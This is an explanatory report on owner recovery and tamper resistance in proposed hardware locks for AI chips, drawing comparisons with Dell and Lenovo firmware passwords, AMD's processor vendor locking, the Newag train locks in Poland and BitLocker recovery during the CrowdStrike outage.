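# Owner recovery and tamper resistance in hardware locks for AI chips

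## What a lock on an AI chip does and who may need to undo it

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or its enclosure that verifies or restricts how people use the chip. Such features are already common. One keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones, and another lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives both examples and proposes using such mechanisms to govern AI. The chips it covers are the specialised processors that data centres link together by the thousand to train and run AI models.

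These chips appeal to regulators because they are physical. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip sits in one place, and only a few companies can design or make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could target them and leave almost all other electronics alone.

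The immediate motive is to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but chips are hard to track once they leave the country. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri recount how a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

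### Mechanisms that report and mechanisms that disable

Some mechanisms only report where a chip is or how much it is used. To find smuggled chips, a server in a known place sends a chip a unique challenge over the internet, the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow down its location. To verify use, a chip would count its operations and sign the total, so that a developer could prove to a regulator how large a training run was without handing over the model.

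Reporting of the first sort is already in use. Fleet Intelligence, a tool from the leading AI-chip designer Nvidia, lets operators verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It was largely optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at AI cloud providers outside the United States, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. It is less clear how much such checks achieve. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges that timed checks followed up by physical inspections would generate leads on smugglers, but that the shortcomings of these checks have received too little attention.

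Other mechanisms would stop or slow a chip. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a signed licence that runs out as the chip works. A cap on connections would leave each chip usable but keep it out of clusters large enough to train the most capable models. A location check, which otherwise only reports, becomes a lock if the chip shuts down when the check fails. Maintenance requirements can also act as locks. In the design that CNAS sketched, a security module would block any chip whose firmware was not valid and up to date. This would force owners to install fixes for newly found faults, but it would also stop the chips of an owner who had merely fallen behind on updates.

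The distinction between reporting and disabling mechanisms matters for recovery because an error in a disabling mechanism stops an honest owner's machines before the owner can explain the problem. If a reporting mechanism errs, the machines keep running while the owner explains the odd reading to an inspector.

Locks that would disable an AI chip on an authority's behalf were still proposals in early December 2026. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The central requirement of the Chip Security Act, a bill still before Congress, is a way to verify whether chips have ended up where they should not be, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

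### The parts of a lock

Nearly all of these designs rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. If a manufacturer stores its public key in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, the chip can check whether an instruction came from the manufacturer.

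Secure boot applies this check at start-up, so the device runs only firmware signed with an approved key. But old firmware also has a valid signature, including versions with faults that attackers know about. Rollback protection blocks old versions with a counter that can only increase. Each release carries a number, and the chip rejects any release whose number is below the counter. Designers can build the counter from fuses, one-time switches inside the chip that nobody can reset, by burning one fuse for each step. CNAS notes that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have firmware verification and rollback protection, though probably not in a form that would withstand someone with physical access to the chip. Rollback protection also restricts honest owners, who cannot go back to the version that worked if a faulty new release has already advanced the counter.

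Attestation lets a device prove to an outsider what it is and what it is running. The device does this by signing a statement with its own key. The proof depends on that key staying secret, because anyone who copied it to a second device could pass the second off as the first.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that stores a computer's keys. As the computer starts, the TPM records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, and it releases a key only if the fingerprints match the expected ones. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and keys away from the rest of the machine and from its owner. Cloud companies use enclaves to run customers' software without being able to read customers' data.

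Enclosures add physical protection. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one erases keys or disables the chip when it detects tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list responses ranging from deleting a key the chip needs at startup to fracturing the silicon.

### Who gets shut out

The owner paid for the chip and has the most obvious claim to get it back. The data centre operator, which may be a different company, has a machine that doesn't work and customers waiting. The manufacturer may need to service a returned part or undo a bad update of its own. The authoriser is whoever holds the keys that permit a locked chip to run, which could be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states. It will sometimes lock a chip in error and need a way to unlock it.

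Ordinary events can lock out a legitimate user. Recovery is hard because each of these events has a dishonest counterpart that leaves much the same evidence.

| Event | Why a legitimate user loses access | Who could present the same picture |
|---|---|---|
| Lost key | The user can no longer authorise an unlock | A thief who never had the key |
| Lost connection | The chip cannot answer a location check or fetch a licence | An operator who cut the connection to hide the chip |
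| Faulty update | The new firmware fails, and rollback protection blocks the old version | An attacker who wants the old version for its known faults |
| False tamper alarm | A bad sensor or a harmless disturbance sets off the response | Someone who did open the enclosure |
| Repair | A replacement part does not match the identity on record | A workshop rebuilding chips for a forbidden use |
| Resale | The register still names the previous owner or site | A smuggler |

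Even rare faults come up regularly in a large AI cluster. Suppose each chip has a one-in-a-million chance of a false tamper alarm on any given day. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, an alarm would go off about every ten days, and because the chips in a training run work in step, one stopped chip can hold up the others. Parts also fail often enough that operators have to keep replacing them. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how a group of chips that will connect only to one another could securely accept a replacement.

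Some leading AI developers want to keep machines off the internet for security, so a lock that needs regular online contact would burden the most careful users most. For resale, CSET recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location through every change of owner. An honest buyer would then depend on that body keeping its records current.

### Wrongful lockout and wrongful unlock

A recovery path is a documented way for a legitimate party to restore a device that has locked by mistake. Any such path has to trade the risk of a wrongful lockout, which leaves a legitimate user without a working device, against the risk of a wrongful unlock, which gives a working device to someone the lock should have stopped.

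Whether to grant an unlock request depends on how likely it is to be dishonest and how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *L* be the harm of leaving an honest user locked out, *U* the harm of unlocking a chip for an attacker, and *p* the probability that a given request is dishonest. Unlocking does less expected harm than refusing when *p* × *U* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or when *p* is below *L* / (*L* + *U*). If a wrongful unlock is nine times as harmful as a wrongful lockout, the authoriser should grant a request only when it is more than 90% sure that the request is honest. Applying stricter rules to the same evidence reduces wrongful unlocks but increases wrongful lockouts, while better evidence can reduce both.

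Often nobody is there to weigh the evidence, so the lock's designers have to decide in advance what happens when something goes wrong. A lock fails closed if an error stops the device, and fails open if the error leaves it usable. The electric lock on a fire exit normally fails open so that a power cut traps nobody inside, while a bank vault fails closed.

An attacker can cause many errors on purpose, by pulling out a cable or cutting the power, and this pushes designers of AI-chip locks towards failing closed. In a timed location check, for example, a slow reply proves little about where a chip is, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could simply assume the worst. If the check is only used for reporting, the owner faces an unpleasant query, but if a lock depends on it, a congested network can shut down an honest data centre. A similar problem arises with a counter that tracks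 a chip's work, which may lose its latest value in a power cut. One remedy they consider is to round the count up at every restart, which stops a cheat from erasing the record but also adds work to honest owners' totals that their chips never did.

Failing closed also means a saboteur could cause a wrongful lockout on purpose. Someone who floods the location servers with traffic, or gains control of the enforcement mechanism, could stop other people's chips without physical access to them.

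### When the owner is the suspect

The usual way to settle a dispute over a locked consumer device is to ask who owns it. A phone lock is meant to protect the owner from thieves, so proof of purchase gives the manufacturer a good reason to unlock the phone.

A lock on an AI chip may be meant to restrain the chip's owner. Chip security has traditionally protected users against outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues note that here "the users themselves could be attackers". CNAS likewise counts anyone who tries to get round a mechanism as an adversary, which can include an ordinary company evading a rule. Proof of ownership is then of little use. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company had ordered his 2,400 chips from a reseller and may well have had a genuine invoice for every one, but an invoice wouldn't show where the chips are now, who is using them and for what, which is what a regulator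 would want to know.

Two other recovery methods common in consumer devices also fail for restricted AI chips. The first is to accept physical possession as part of the proof, because someone who can open the case or hold down a button is probably entitled to reset the machine. But an owner under suspicion also has possession, along with plenty of time and perhaps a laboratory. The second is to let owners keep their own recovery key. Giving that key to the owner of a restricted chip would defeat the lock, so someone else has to hold it. The owner then depends on the holder to be competent and honest, and to still be in business when something goes wrong.

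This contrast has exceptions. Some video games already use a TPM against the PC's owner, to prevent cheating. A lock on an AI chip can also help the chip's owner, since a chip that needs a licence is worth less to a thief. Most people whom such a lock shuts out by mistake will presumably be honest, but the authoriser cannot tell from proof of ownership who is honest.

### Four questions for any lock

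1. Who can unlock the device? It may be the owner alone, the manufacturer, a regulator, or several parties who must agree. A way in that is hidden from the owner, or that people outside the intended group can use, is a backdoor, whatever its designers call it.

2. What proof do they need? A password shows knowledge, a receipt shows purchase, and a signed location report shows roughly where a chip is. Each of these can be sound and still fail to answer the doubt that led to the lock.

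3. How many devices does one leaked secret open? An unlock code tied to a single chip's identity number opens that chip. The private key that signs such codes opens every chip that trusts it. Sometimes even a few devices are enough to do damage: where a rule limits the size of clusters, O'Gara and colleagues warn, a handful of compromised chips could serve as a bridge between groups that the rule is supposed to keep apart.

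4. Can anyone reverse a mistake? A manufacturer may be able to reload an erased key, but nobody can restore a burnt fuse or a shattered chip. Wrongful unlocks can be just as final. Once a chip is running freely in a country that admits no inspectors, the authoriser may have no means of locking it again.

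## Firmware locks on laptops, servers and trains

If an owner forgets a laptop's firmware password, Dell will provide a code that unlocks the machine. Lenovo has no such code for its business laptops and offers to replace the main circuit board for a fee. A lock on AMD's server processors is stricter because nobody can undo it. A long dispute over Polish trains concerns a lock that the manufacturer denies exists.

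### Where a laptop keeps its password

The password belongs to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer and then loads an operating system such as Windows. Newer machines use a successor called UEFI, though makers often keep the old name. A Dell computer can have three such passwords, according to Dell's *How to Reset, Remove, or Recover BIOS Passwords*. A system password is needed to start the computer. A setup password, which Lenovo calls a supervisor password, is needed to change the firmware's settings. A hard drive password locks the drive and its data.

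Replacing a locked laptop's disk removes Windows and the previous user's files, but not the system and setup passwords, which are stored elsewhere. On older ThinkPad business laptops, the supervisor password is in a memory chip on the main board. According to OS/2 Museum, a computer history website, this chip keeps its contents even without batteries. The hard drive password, however, stays with the drive. Forgetting it generally makes the drive worthless, since removing the password often costs more than a new drive, if it can be removed at all.

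### A release code or a new board

To get a release code from Dell, the owner contacts technical support with proof of ownership and the error code that the locked computer displays. Dell then supplies a code that unlocks that computer. This is the only method for laptops. Most Dell desktops also have a jumper, a small removable connector inside the case that clears the passwords, and anyone who can open the case can use it without proof of ownership. Laptops may lack a jumper because they are much easier to steal. Dell cannot create release codes for NVMe drives, a fast type of solid-state storage.

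For ThinkPads, Lenovo's *What to do if you forget your supervisor password* states that no service procedure removes the password, but that an authorised provider can replace the board at the customer's expense. Lenovo's *Set supervisor password*, which covers the ThinkBook, another business line, adds that Lenovo's authorised technicians cannot reset the password either, and that the customer must show proof of purchase to get a new board. Presumably Lenovo asks for proof because a new board makes a locked laptop usable by whoever brings it in.

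An honest customer who is locked out is clearly better off with Dell, which requires only a receipt and a conversation with a support agent. Lenovo requires replacing the main board, which in a modern laptop usually carries the processor as well. But Lenovo's recovery process can be abused in fewer ways. Because it uses no release codes, a thief cannot get one by deceiving a support agent, and an outsider cannot discover how to generate them. Replacing one laptop's board also does not help unlock another.

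Lenovo's approach would be much harsher for owners of AI chips. A laptop owner who replaces the board keeps the screen, the case and the disk. If the lock is inside an AI chip, replacing the part that holds the lock means replacing the chip, so the owner would recover nothing of value.

### Recovery codes that outsiders could make

Dell acknowledged in a security advisory, *DSA-2020-119* (2020), that unauthorised tools could generate its recovery passwords. Anyone with such a tool and physical access to a locked computer could unlock it as Dell's support staff do, but without proof of purchase. The fault affected most of Dell's business computers and some consumer models.

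Dell rated the severity at 5.1 out of 10, or medium, partly because an attacker has to be at the machine to use the tools. According to Dell, a recovery password does not bypass the Windows login, decrypt an encrypted drive, or let an attacker install unsigned firmware. Using one removes the old password, so the owner can tell afterwards that someone has done it. Owners who set a hard drive password can also choose to have the drive wiped if anyone uses a recovery password on it.

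These limits protect data much better than they protect the machine. A thief who wants to sell a laptop doesn't need its files, and requiring physical presence doesn't stop someone who already has the laptop. If the owner gets it back, it may also be less secure than they believe, because an attacker who got into the firmware settings could have turned off secure boot or changed how the TPM works.

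Dell still offered the release codes on its support page in April 2026, six years after the advisory. For customers worried about the tools, it recommends a setting called Master Password Lockout, which most of its business computers have had since 2011. The setting disables recovery passwords, including the genuine ones from Dell. This is in effect Lenovo's policy, since Dell warns that it will then be unable to help anyone who forgets a password, and that the board or drive will need replacing.

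The lockout is off by default, at least on the XPS 13 9305, according to Dell's service manual. That default suits someone with one laptop who is more likely to forget the password than to lose the laptop to a thief with the right tool. A company that keeps reliable password records is less likely to be harmed by the lockout and benefits more from it. Dell can leave the choice to customers because the same customer bears the risks of both a forgotten password and a theft.

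On an AI chip meant to restrain its owner, the authoriser would have to make the choice, and it would have less reason than the owner to worry about a lockout.

### Processors tied to one manufacturer

AMD's Platform Secure Boot, a form of secure boot that begins in the processor, protects servers against malware hidden in firmware. Such malware runs before the operating system does, so antivirus software may never detect it, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it.

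In a statement published in ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* (September 2020), AMD described how its EPYC server processors become locked to one manufacturer. The processors leave the factory unlocked and can start in any manufacturer's compatible machine. If the first machine a processor is installed in has the locking feature enabled, it sets fuses in the processor that tie it to the manufacturer's signing key. From then on, a small security processor inside the chip allows a machine to start only if its firmware is signed with that key. The firmware in turn checks the software that loads the operating system.

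ServeTheHome had come across the effect by accident in 2018. Its reviewers tried an EPYC processor in a Dell server and found it no longer worked in their other test machines. They could still swap processors between Supermicro and Tyan servers, as long as the processors had never been in the Dell.

The restriction rarely matters to the first owner, because if a motherboard fails, the processor will work in a replacement from the same manufacturer. It matters when the processor is resold, because once the fuses are set, only people with that manufacturer's machines can use it. Recyclers often break up old servers and sell the processors separately, especially those from the largest cloud companies, whose machines don't fit into ordinary data centres. New processors are also resold, because a buyer may find it cheaper to order a server with a basic processor and replace it with a better one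 bought elsewhere.

A buyer cannot tell from the outside of a processor whether its fuses are set or whose key they record. ServeTheHome advised sellers to document which machine each processor came from, because the second-hand market did not track this.

Dell told ServeTheHome that moving a processor to another brand of server was "a rather limited use case" and that it wanted to err on the side of security. ServeTheHome expected the feature to produce more electronic waste, while Dell pointed to its recycling programmes. Neither gave figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The first buyer gets the protection but may lose some resale value, and a later buyer can end up with a processor that doesn't work.

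Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), another large server maker, appears to have avoided most of this problem. It first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself. HPE permanently stores the means of checking its firmware in its own management chip, which is separate from the processor. Its servers therefore reject altered firmware, but their processors can still be moved to other servers. This may protect less against someone who replaces the whole board, since the check would be removed with it. That seems a small loss for most buyers, and HPE's design suggests that Dell could have had much of the security without locking the most reusable part of the server.

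Lenovo followed Dell's approach. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo used the lock on EPYC servers and on workstations with AMD's Threadripper Pro processors. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* reports that it extended the lock to desktop computers. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* reports that the stated purpose includes deterring theft. The lock is a rather crude way to do this, because a stolen processor still works in another machine that uses the same key, and an owner with proof of purchase cannot release a processor for use anywhere else.

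ServeTheHome suggested one remedy, a second fuse that would make a processor permanently "un-securable". The processor would then run in ordinary machines but never again in one that requires secure firmware. The site noted that someone could set the fuse and sell the processor to a buyer who needed a secure one, so the fuse's state would have to be visible from outside. The idea makes sense for a lock that protects the owner, because later owners give up only their own protection. On an AI chip, such a fuse would help smugglers by permanently removing a restriction.

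### Trains that stopped at rival workshops

AMD and Dell told the public about their locks, though many buyers missed the news, but Polish railways had no such notice when their trains began to fail. The manufacturer Newag had sold its Impuls electric trains to several regional operators. One of them, Koleje Dolnośląskie in Lower Silesia, hired an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), to service its trains. After servicing, the trains would not start, and SPS could find no error.

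Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, reports that the railway began charging SPS penalties before anyone knew the cause of the stoppages, and that these eventually reached 2 million złoty (€462,000). The railway concluded that SPS lacked the skill to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found them to be working. At one point more than half of the trains were out of service, according to the trade site RAILTARGET, and the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that its 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention.

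SPS then hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to examine the software in the trains' onboard controllers. They presented their findings in December 2023. They had found locks in 24 of the 29 trains they analysed, which came from several operators. The locks stopped a train under conditions that varied from train to train. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reported that one version was triggered when a train's GPS position was inside a competitor's workshop for ten days. Other trains locked after standing still for 21 days, or after someone fitted a part whose serial number the manufacturer had not approved. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* also mentions trains that would not start after travelling a million kilometres.

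*Newag admits*, Woźniak's October 2024 article for the Polish news outlet OKO.press, describes a train with a date-based lock. The train stops on 21 November each year, works again on 1 December, stops again on 21 December and recovers on 1 January. The first date matches servicing that an independent workshop had scheduled for November 2021. Whoever wrote the condition apparently had only that appointment in mind.

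None of these triggers detects bad repair work. The lock used a train's GPS position as a proxy for who was servicing it. A train that stood still for three weeks might have been undergoing an unauthorised overhaul or waiting for spare parts. The railways had chosen these workshops, so the lock stopped the trains for something their owners were entitled to do. Proposed location restrictions on AI chips would serve a declared public purpose, but they would also depend on a list of permitted or forbidden places. Owners who cannot read that list would be unable to tell whether a restriction is lawful or commercial.

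Much of the damage came from the lock being secret. If SPS had known that a train would stop working after ten days at its workshop, it could have shown the railway that its work was not to blame. Instead, SPS looked incompetent, and the lock steered business back to the manufacturer without anyone having to refuse SPS anything.

### Getting the trains running again

The researchers also reported an undocumented way to unlock a train by pressing certain buttons in the driver's cab. A later software update removed it. This was a backdoor because the owners did not know about it, although it would have helped them.

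Without it, operators had to go to Newag. Some told a parliamentary group that they had paid more than €20,000 to have a single train unlocked, a job that took Newag ten minutes, according to *We've not been trained for this*, a talk by the researchers themselves (Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz, 2024). When Woźniak asked the company how its technicians had done it, a spokesman replied that they had restored the integrity of the systems through "diagnostics, verification, and validation", and did not elaborate.

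Dragon Sector got trains moving by changing settings stored in the controllers, without modifying the program itself. A modified program would have needed new certification before the trains could legally run on public tracks. One train locked by date, and since that trigger was in the program, the researchers left it in place. Even an owner who knows exactly what is wrong may therefore be unable to fix it, because legitimate safety rules also restrict changes to faulty software.

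Independent repair mattered here not only for price but also because it exposed the lock. Newag's technicians could restart the trains but had not told the railways about any lock. The railways learned of it because a competitor had a financial reason to look and could hire people able to read the controllers' software. Some AI chip designs would deliberately prevent the owner from accessing the firmware. That would make the lock harder to defeat, but it would also prevent this kind of discovery unless the rules gave an outside inspector access.

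### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag denies building any locks into its trains. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors had tampered with the software, and in April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function. Newag's own account of the affair, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), blames "anomalies" on unauthorised interference and accuses the researchers of endangering passengers. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reported that Newag also demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service, but could not substantiate its safety claim. Dragon Sector replied, in a statement quoted by Railway Technology, that all the trains still ran on their original software.

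The researchers were working for SPS, which had 2 million złoty in penalties at stake, so their word alone might not settle the matter. But Poland's national computer emergency team judged their conclusions trustworthy. A director of another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only with these trains. Newag's lawsuit states that the researchers installed no modified software, which makes it hard for the company to maintain its explanation that they added the locks. Someone else might have added them earlier, but Newag has not convincingly explained who did it or how.

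The concession makes sense as a legal tactic. In Top System, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into something a person can read) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that this ruling does not cover Dragon Sector, because the researchers only changed a stored value and so repaired nothing in the software and had no need to decompile it. Woźniak objects that nobody could have known which value to change without first studying the program. His objection seems right in practice, since a repairer learns how small the fix is only after finding the fault. Under Newag's reading, an owner's right to investigate a lock would depend on what the investigation found.

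Newag brought the copyright case in Warsaw against SPS and the researchers, seeking almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, it asked for a closed trial and the judge refused. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) also listed defamation among the claims, and Kowalczyk and colleagues described accusations of unfair competition.

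Poland's Internal Security Agency referred the Newag case to prosecutors in October 2022, more than a year before the public heard of it. Prosecutors in Nowy Sącz initially played it down, and the regional office in Kraków took over after the findings came out. The antitrust authority opened its own inquiry, and a parliamentary group held three hearings in early 2024. By December 2024 the researchers had counted six official investigations, two of them criminal.

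By July 2025, Newag was pursuing two lawsuits against SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*. Three more trains had locked up the month before. Newag at first refused to unlock them, then gave in.

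## TPMs and BitLocker recovery keys

A firmware password can stop a thief from using a laptop, but it doesn't encrypt the files on the disk. BitLocker, which is built into Windows, does. Users usually don't have to enter anything, because the computer's TPM releases the disk's key at each start. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 no longer triggers BitLocker recovery screen* (2026) notes that a clean installation of Windows 11 turns BitLocker on automatically and that most users don't know it. Some find out when the TPM withholds the key and they have to enter a 48-digit recovery key.

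### How a TPM seals a disk key

The TPM records each start-up in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only send the TPM a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of code, and the TPM then computes:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new fingerprint)

*Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that the register's final value represents one particular sequence of program fingerprints. If a single program is different, missing or out of order, the final value will be different.

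BitLocker uses these registers in four steps:

1. When the computer powers on, the first piece of firmware takes the fingerprint of the next piece, sends it to the TPM, and only then runs that piece. Nobody should be able to rewrite the first piece, since malware there could report false fingerprints for everything after it.
2. Each program does the same for the next one, up to the boot manager, the program that starts Windows.
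3. When BitLocker is set up, the TPM encrypts the disk key and ties it to the register values of a normal start. This is called sealing. The TPM's own root key, which never leaves the chip, protects the result, so no other computer can unseal it.
4. At later starts, the TPM releases the disk key only if the registers hold the same values again.

The boot manager then changes one register before it hands over control. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*, this stops a rogue operating system from retrieving the key from the TPM a second time.

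Sealing is stricter than secure boot, which would accept a new version of a program as long as it had an approved signature.

### Why a genuine update looks like tampering

The TPM can detect that a measurement has changed, but not who changed the software or why. A firmware update from the manufacturer and malware planted by a thief both produce a value that doesn't match. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists other harmless events that can lead to the recovery screen, such as docking a laptop, replacing the motherboard and moving the drive to a new computer.

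Owners can avoid the problem by suspending BitLocker before a planned change. The files stay encrypted, the computer starts with its new firmware, and BitLocker seals the key to the new measurements. This only helps if someone knows the change is coming. Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* covers three laptop models on which a genuine update could trigger the recovery screen when installed through Windows Update. The same update caused no trouble when owners installed it with Dell's own tool or downloaded it from Dell's website, presumably because Dell's installer suspends BitLocker first.

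The TPM specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), calls this weakness "brittleness" and offers a remedy. The creator of a sealed key can choose to accept any set of measurements that a named party has signed. A manufacturer would sign the values that its new firmware produces, and the TPM would release the disk key after the update without any recovery. The signer has to confirm only that the values are the expected ones, not that the firmware is safe.

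This remedy makes the signing key very valuable, because whoever controls it can approve altered firmware for every machine that trusts it. Old approvals also remain valid, so a machine rolled back to firmware with known faults can still unseal its key. A second version keeps the current policy in the TPM's memory and accepts only that policy, which works rather like rollback protection.

The same choice would arise for an AI chip that sealed a key to its firmware. Its owner could not be allowed to suspend the check, because a smuggler would use the gap to load other firmware. Signed measurements would suit an authoriser better, but a late or missing signature could stop every chip that had installed the update.

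### What the 48-digit key does

The recovery key unlocks the drive without the TPM. It works even if the TPM is dead or the drive is in another machine, and no matter what software ran at start-up. Anyone who has the key can read everything on the drive. Each key belongs to one device, so a leaked key exposes only that device's data.

Large organisations can also set up a data recovery agent, a certificate that opens every drive covered by the organisation's policy. Microsoft describes it as "a master key for BitLocker". It saves staff from searching for thousands of separate keys, but anyone who stole its private key could open any of those drives.

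A user who doesn't have the recovery key and can't undo the change that triggered the request for it has to reset the computer and lose all the files on it. *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key* warns that Microsoft's support staff cannot retrieve, provide or recreate a lost key. Microsoft has no equivalent of Dell's release codes, so there is no method of generating them for outsiders to copy.

BitLocker is meant to protect data, while a chip lock is meant to control who can use the hardware. After a reset, the owner or a thief can use the computer again, and only the data is lost. The owner of a locked AI chip would probably have copies of the data elsewhere and would need the machine back. A regulator would accept erasing the chip's data but not letting just anyone restart it.

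### Slowing down guesses

BitLocker can also require a PIN before the TPM releases the disk key. Someone who steals the laptop could try every PIN in turn, so the TPM limits the number of wrong guesses. Under the settings described in Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, a current TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses. The count then drops by one for every ten minutes the computer is on, which allows one more guess. It reaches zero after 320 minutes without a wrong guess.

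At one guess every ten minutes, an attacker would need about ten weeks to try all 10,000 four-digit PINs and about 19 years to try a million six-digit PINs. Older settings allowed one guess every two hours, so trying every four-digit PIN would have taken a little over two years. Microsoft later raised the minimum length to six characters and shortened the wait. The two extra digits more than made up for the faster guessing, and an honest user who mistypes now waits ten minutes instead of two hours.

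The TPM keeps one count of wrong guesses for all its keys, so wrong guesses at one key can block the use of others. A correct guess does not reset the count. If it did, an attacker could clear the count by creating a key with a known password and using it. An administrator with the TPM's owner password can clear the lockout at once, but entering a wrong owner password blocks further attempts to clear it this way for 24 hours.

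A TPM can count a failure even when nobody has made a guess. A reader's comment on Microsoft's *TPM Lockout* points out that, under the specification, a TPM adds one failure when it restarts after losing power without shutting down properly. Otherwise an attacker might cut the power to hide a wrong guess. O'Gara and colleagues' idea of rounding up an AI chip's work count after a restart follows the same logic, but the extra work would stay on the chip's record, while the TPM's extra failure expires within minutes.

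This kind of lock suits honest users well because it expires on its own. It relies on the fact that someone who knows the PIN needs only a few tries, while a thief may need thousands. But a smuggler who has a valid password for an AI chip would pass on the first try.

By default, BitLocker uses the TPM without a PIN. Attackers with physical access have found ways around this TPM-only protection, and Microsoft recommends adding a PIN to protect against skilled attackers with plenty of time. Someone must then type the PIN whenever the machine restarts, which is impractical for servers that restart unattended. Microsoft's Network Unlock feature lets a machine start without the PIN while it has a wired connection to a particular company server. If that server is unreachable, someone has to enter the PIN.

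### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for Falcon Sensor, its computer security program. Microsoft estimated that the file left about 8.5 million Windows machines unable to start.

BitLocker complicated the repair, although it had not caused the failure. Someone had to restart each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. On encrypted machines this often required the recovery key. Many companies keep these keys in Active Directory, a Microsoft system for managing accounts and computers that runs on the companies' own servers. The first step in CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024) was therefore to look up the key there.

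Some companies could not do so because the outage had put their keys out of reach, TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports. If a company stored its recovery keys on a directory server that was encrypted and also ran Falcon, it could need one of those keys to repair the server. Miller (2024), in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*, found that organisations without a plan for BitLocker recovery had to make expensive manual repairs to many machines.

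Other ways to get into the machines soon appeared. CrowdStrike published an experimental procedure on 20 July, after a similar one had spread on social media. Microsoft updated its own repair tool, and Windows Central's *Updated CrowdStrike recovery tool can save you from Blue Screen of Death* reported that anyone with local administrator rights could now repair some machines without the recovery key. The start-up software on these machines had not changed, so the TPM would presumably still release the disk key. An administrator's password was reasonable proof that the person was authorised to make the repair.

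This outage differed from an ordinary lockout in the number of machines affected. If a help desk needs ten minutes to check a caller's identity and read out a key, it can handle a few lost keys a day, but 10,000 locked machines would take almost 1,700 hours of staff time. A bad firmware release for AI chips could likewise lock a whole cluster at once. An authoriser that examined each chip separately would either keep the owner waiting for weeks or start skipping the checks. It would need a way to unlock many chips together, set up before the failure and independent of the failed machines.

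### Updates that triggered the recovery screen

Later that month, Microsoft's own July 2024 security update also sent some encrypted Windows 10 and 11 machines to the recovery screen. TechSpot (2024) reported that users had to find and enter their keys while Microsoft looked for the cause. In May 2025, another update did the same to Windows 10 machines, and Microsoft's *Windows 10, version 22H2 known issues and notifications* said the screen could appear repeatedly.

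The October 2025 updates mainly affected machines with Intel processors and Connected Standby, a feature that keeps a computer on the network while it sleeps. Users had to enter the recovery key once, and the machine then started normally. Microsoft fixed the fault by rolling back part of the update, but Petri's *October 2025 Updates May Trigger Unexpected BitLocker Recovery on Windows Devices* notes that administrators had to deploy the rollback themselves. According to heise online's *Windows*, Microsoft had described the problem only in a notice for paying administrators, so other users had no public explanation of why they were asked for a key.

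*April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026) describes the next fault in much more detail. Microsoft was replacing Secure Boot certificates that would begin to expire in June, and some machines were due to receive a boot manager signed under a newer certificate. On a limited number of them, mostly company machines, administrators had configured BitLocker to check the register that records the state of Secure Boot, even though Windows reported that it could not bind the key to that register. The new boot manager could change the measurements, in which case the TPM withheld the key at the first restart. Again, users had to enter the recovery key only once.

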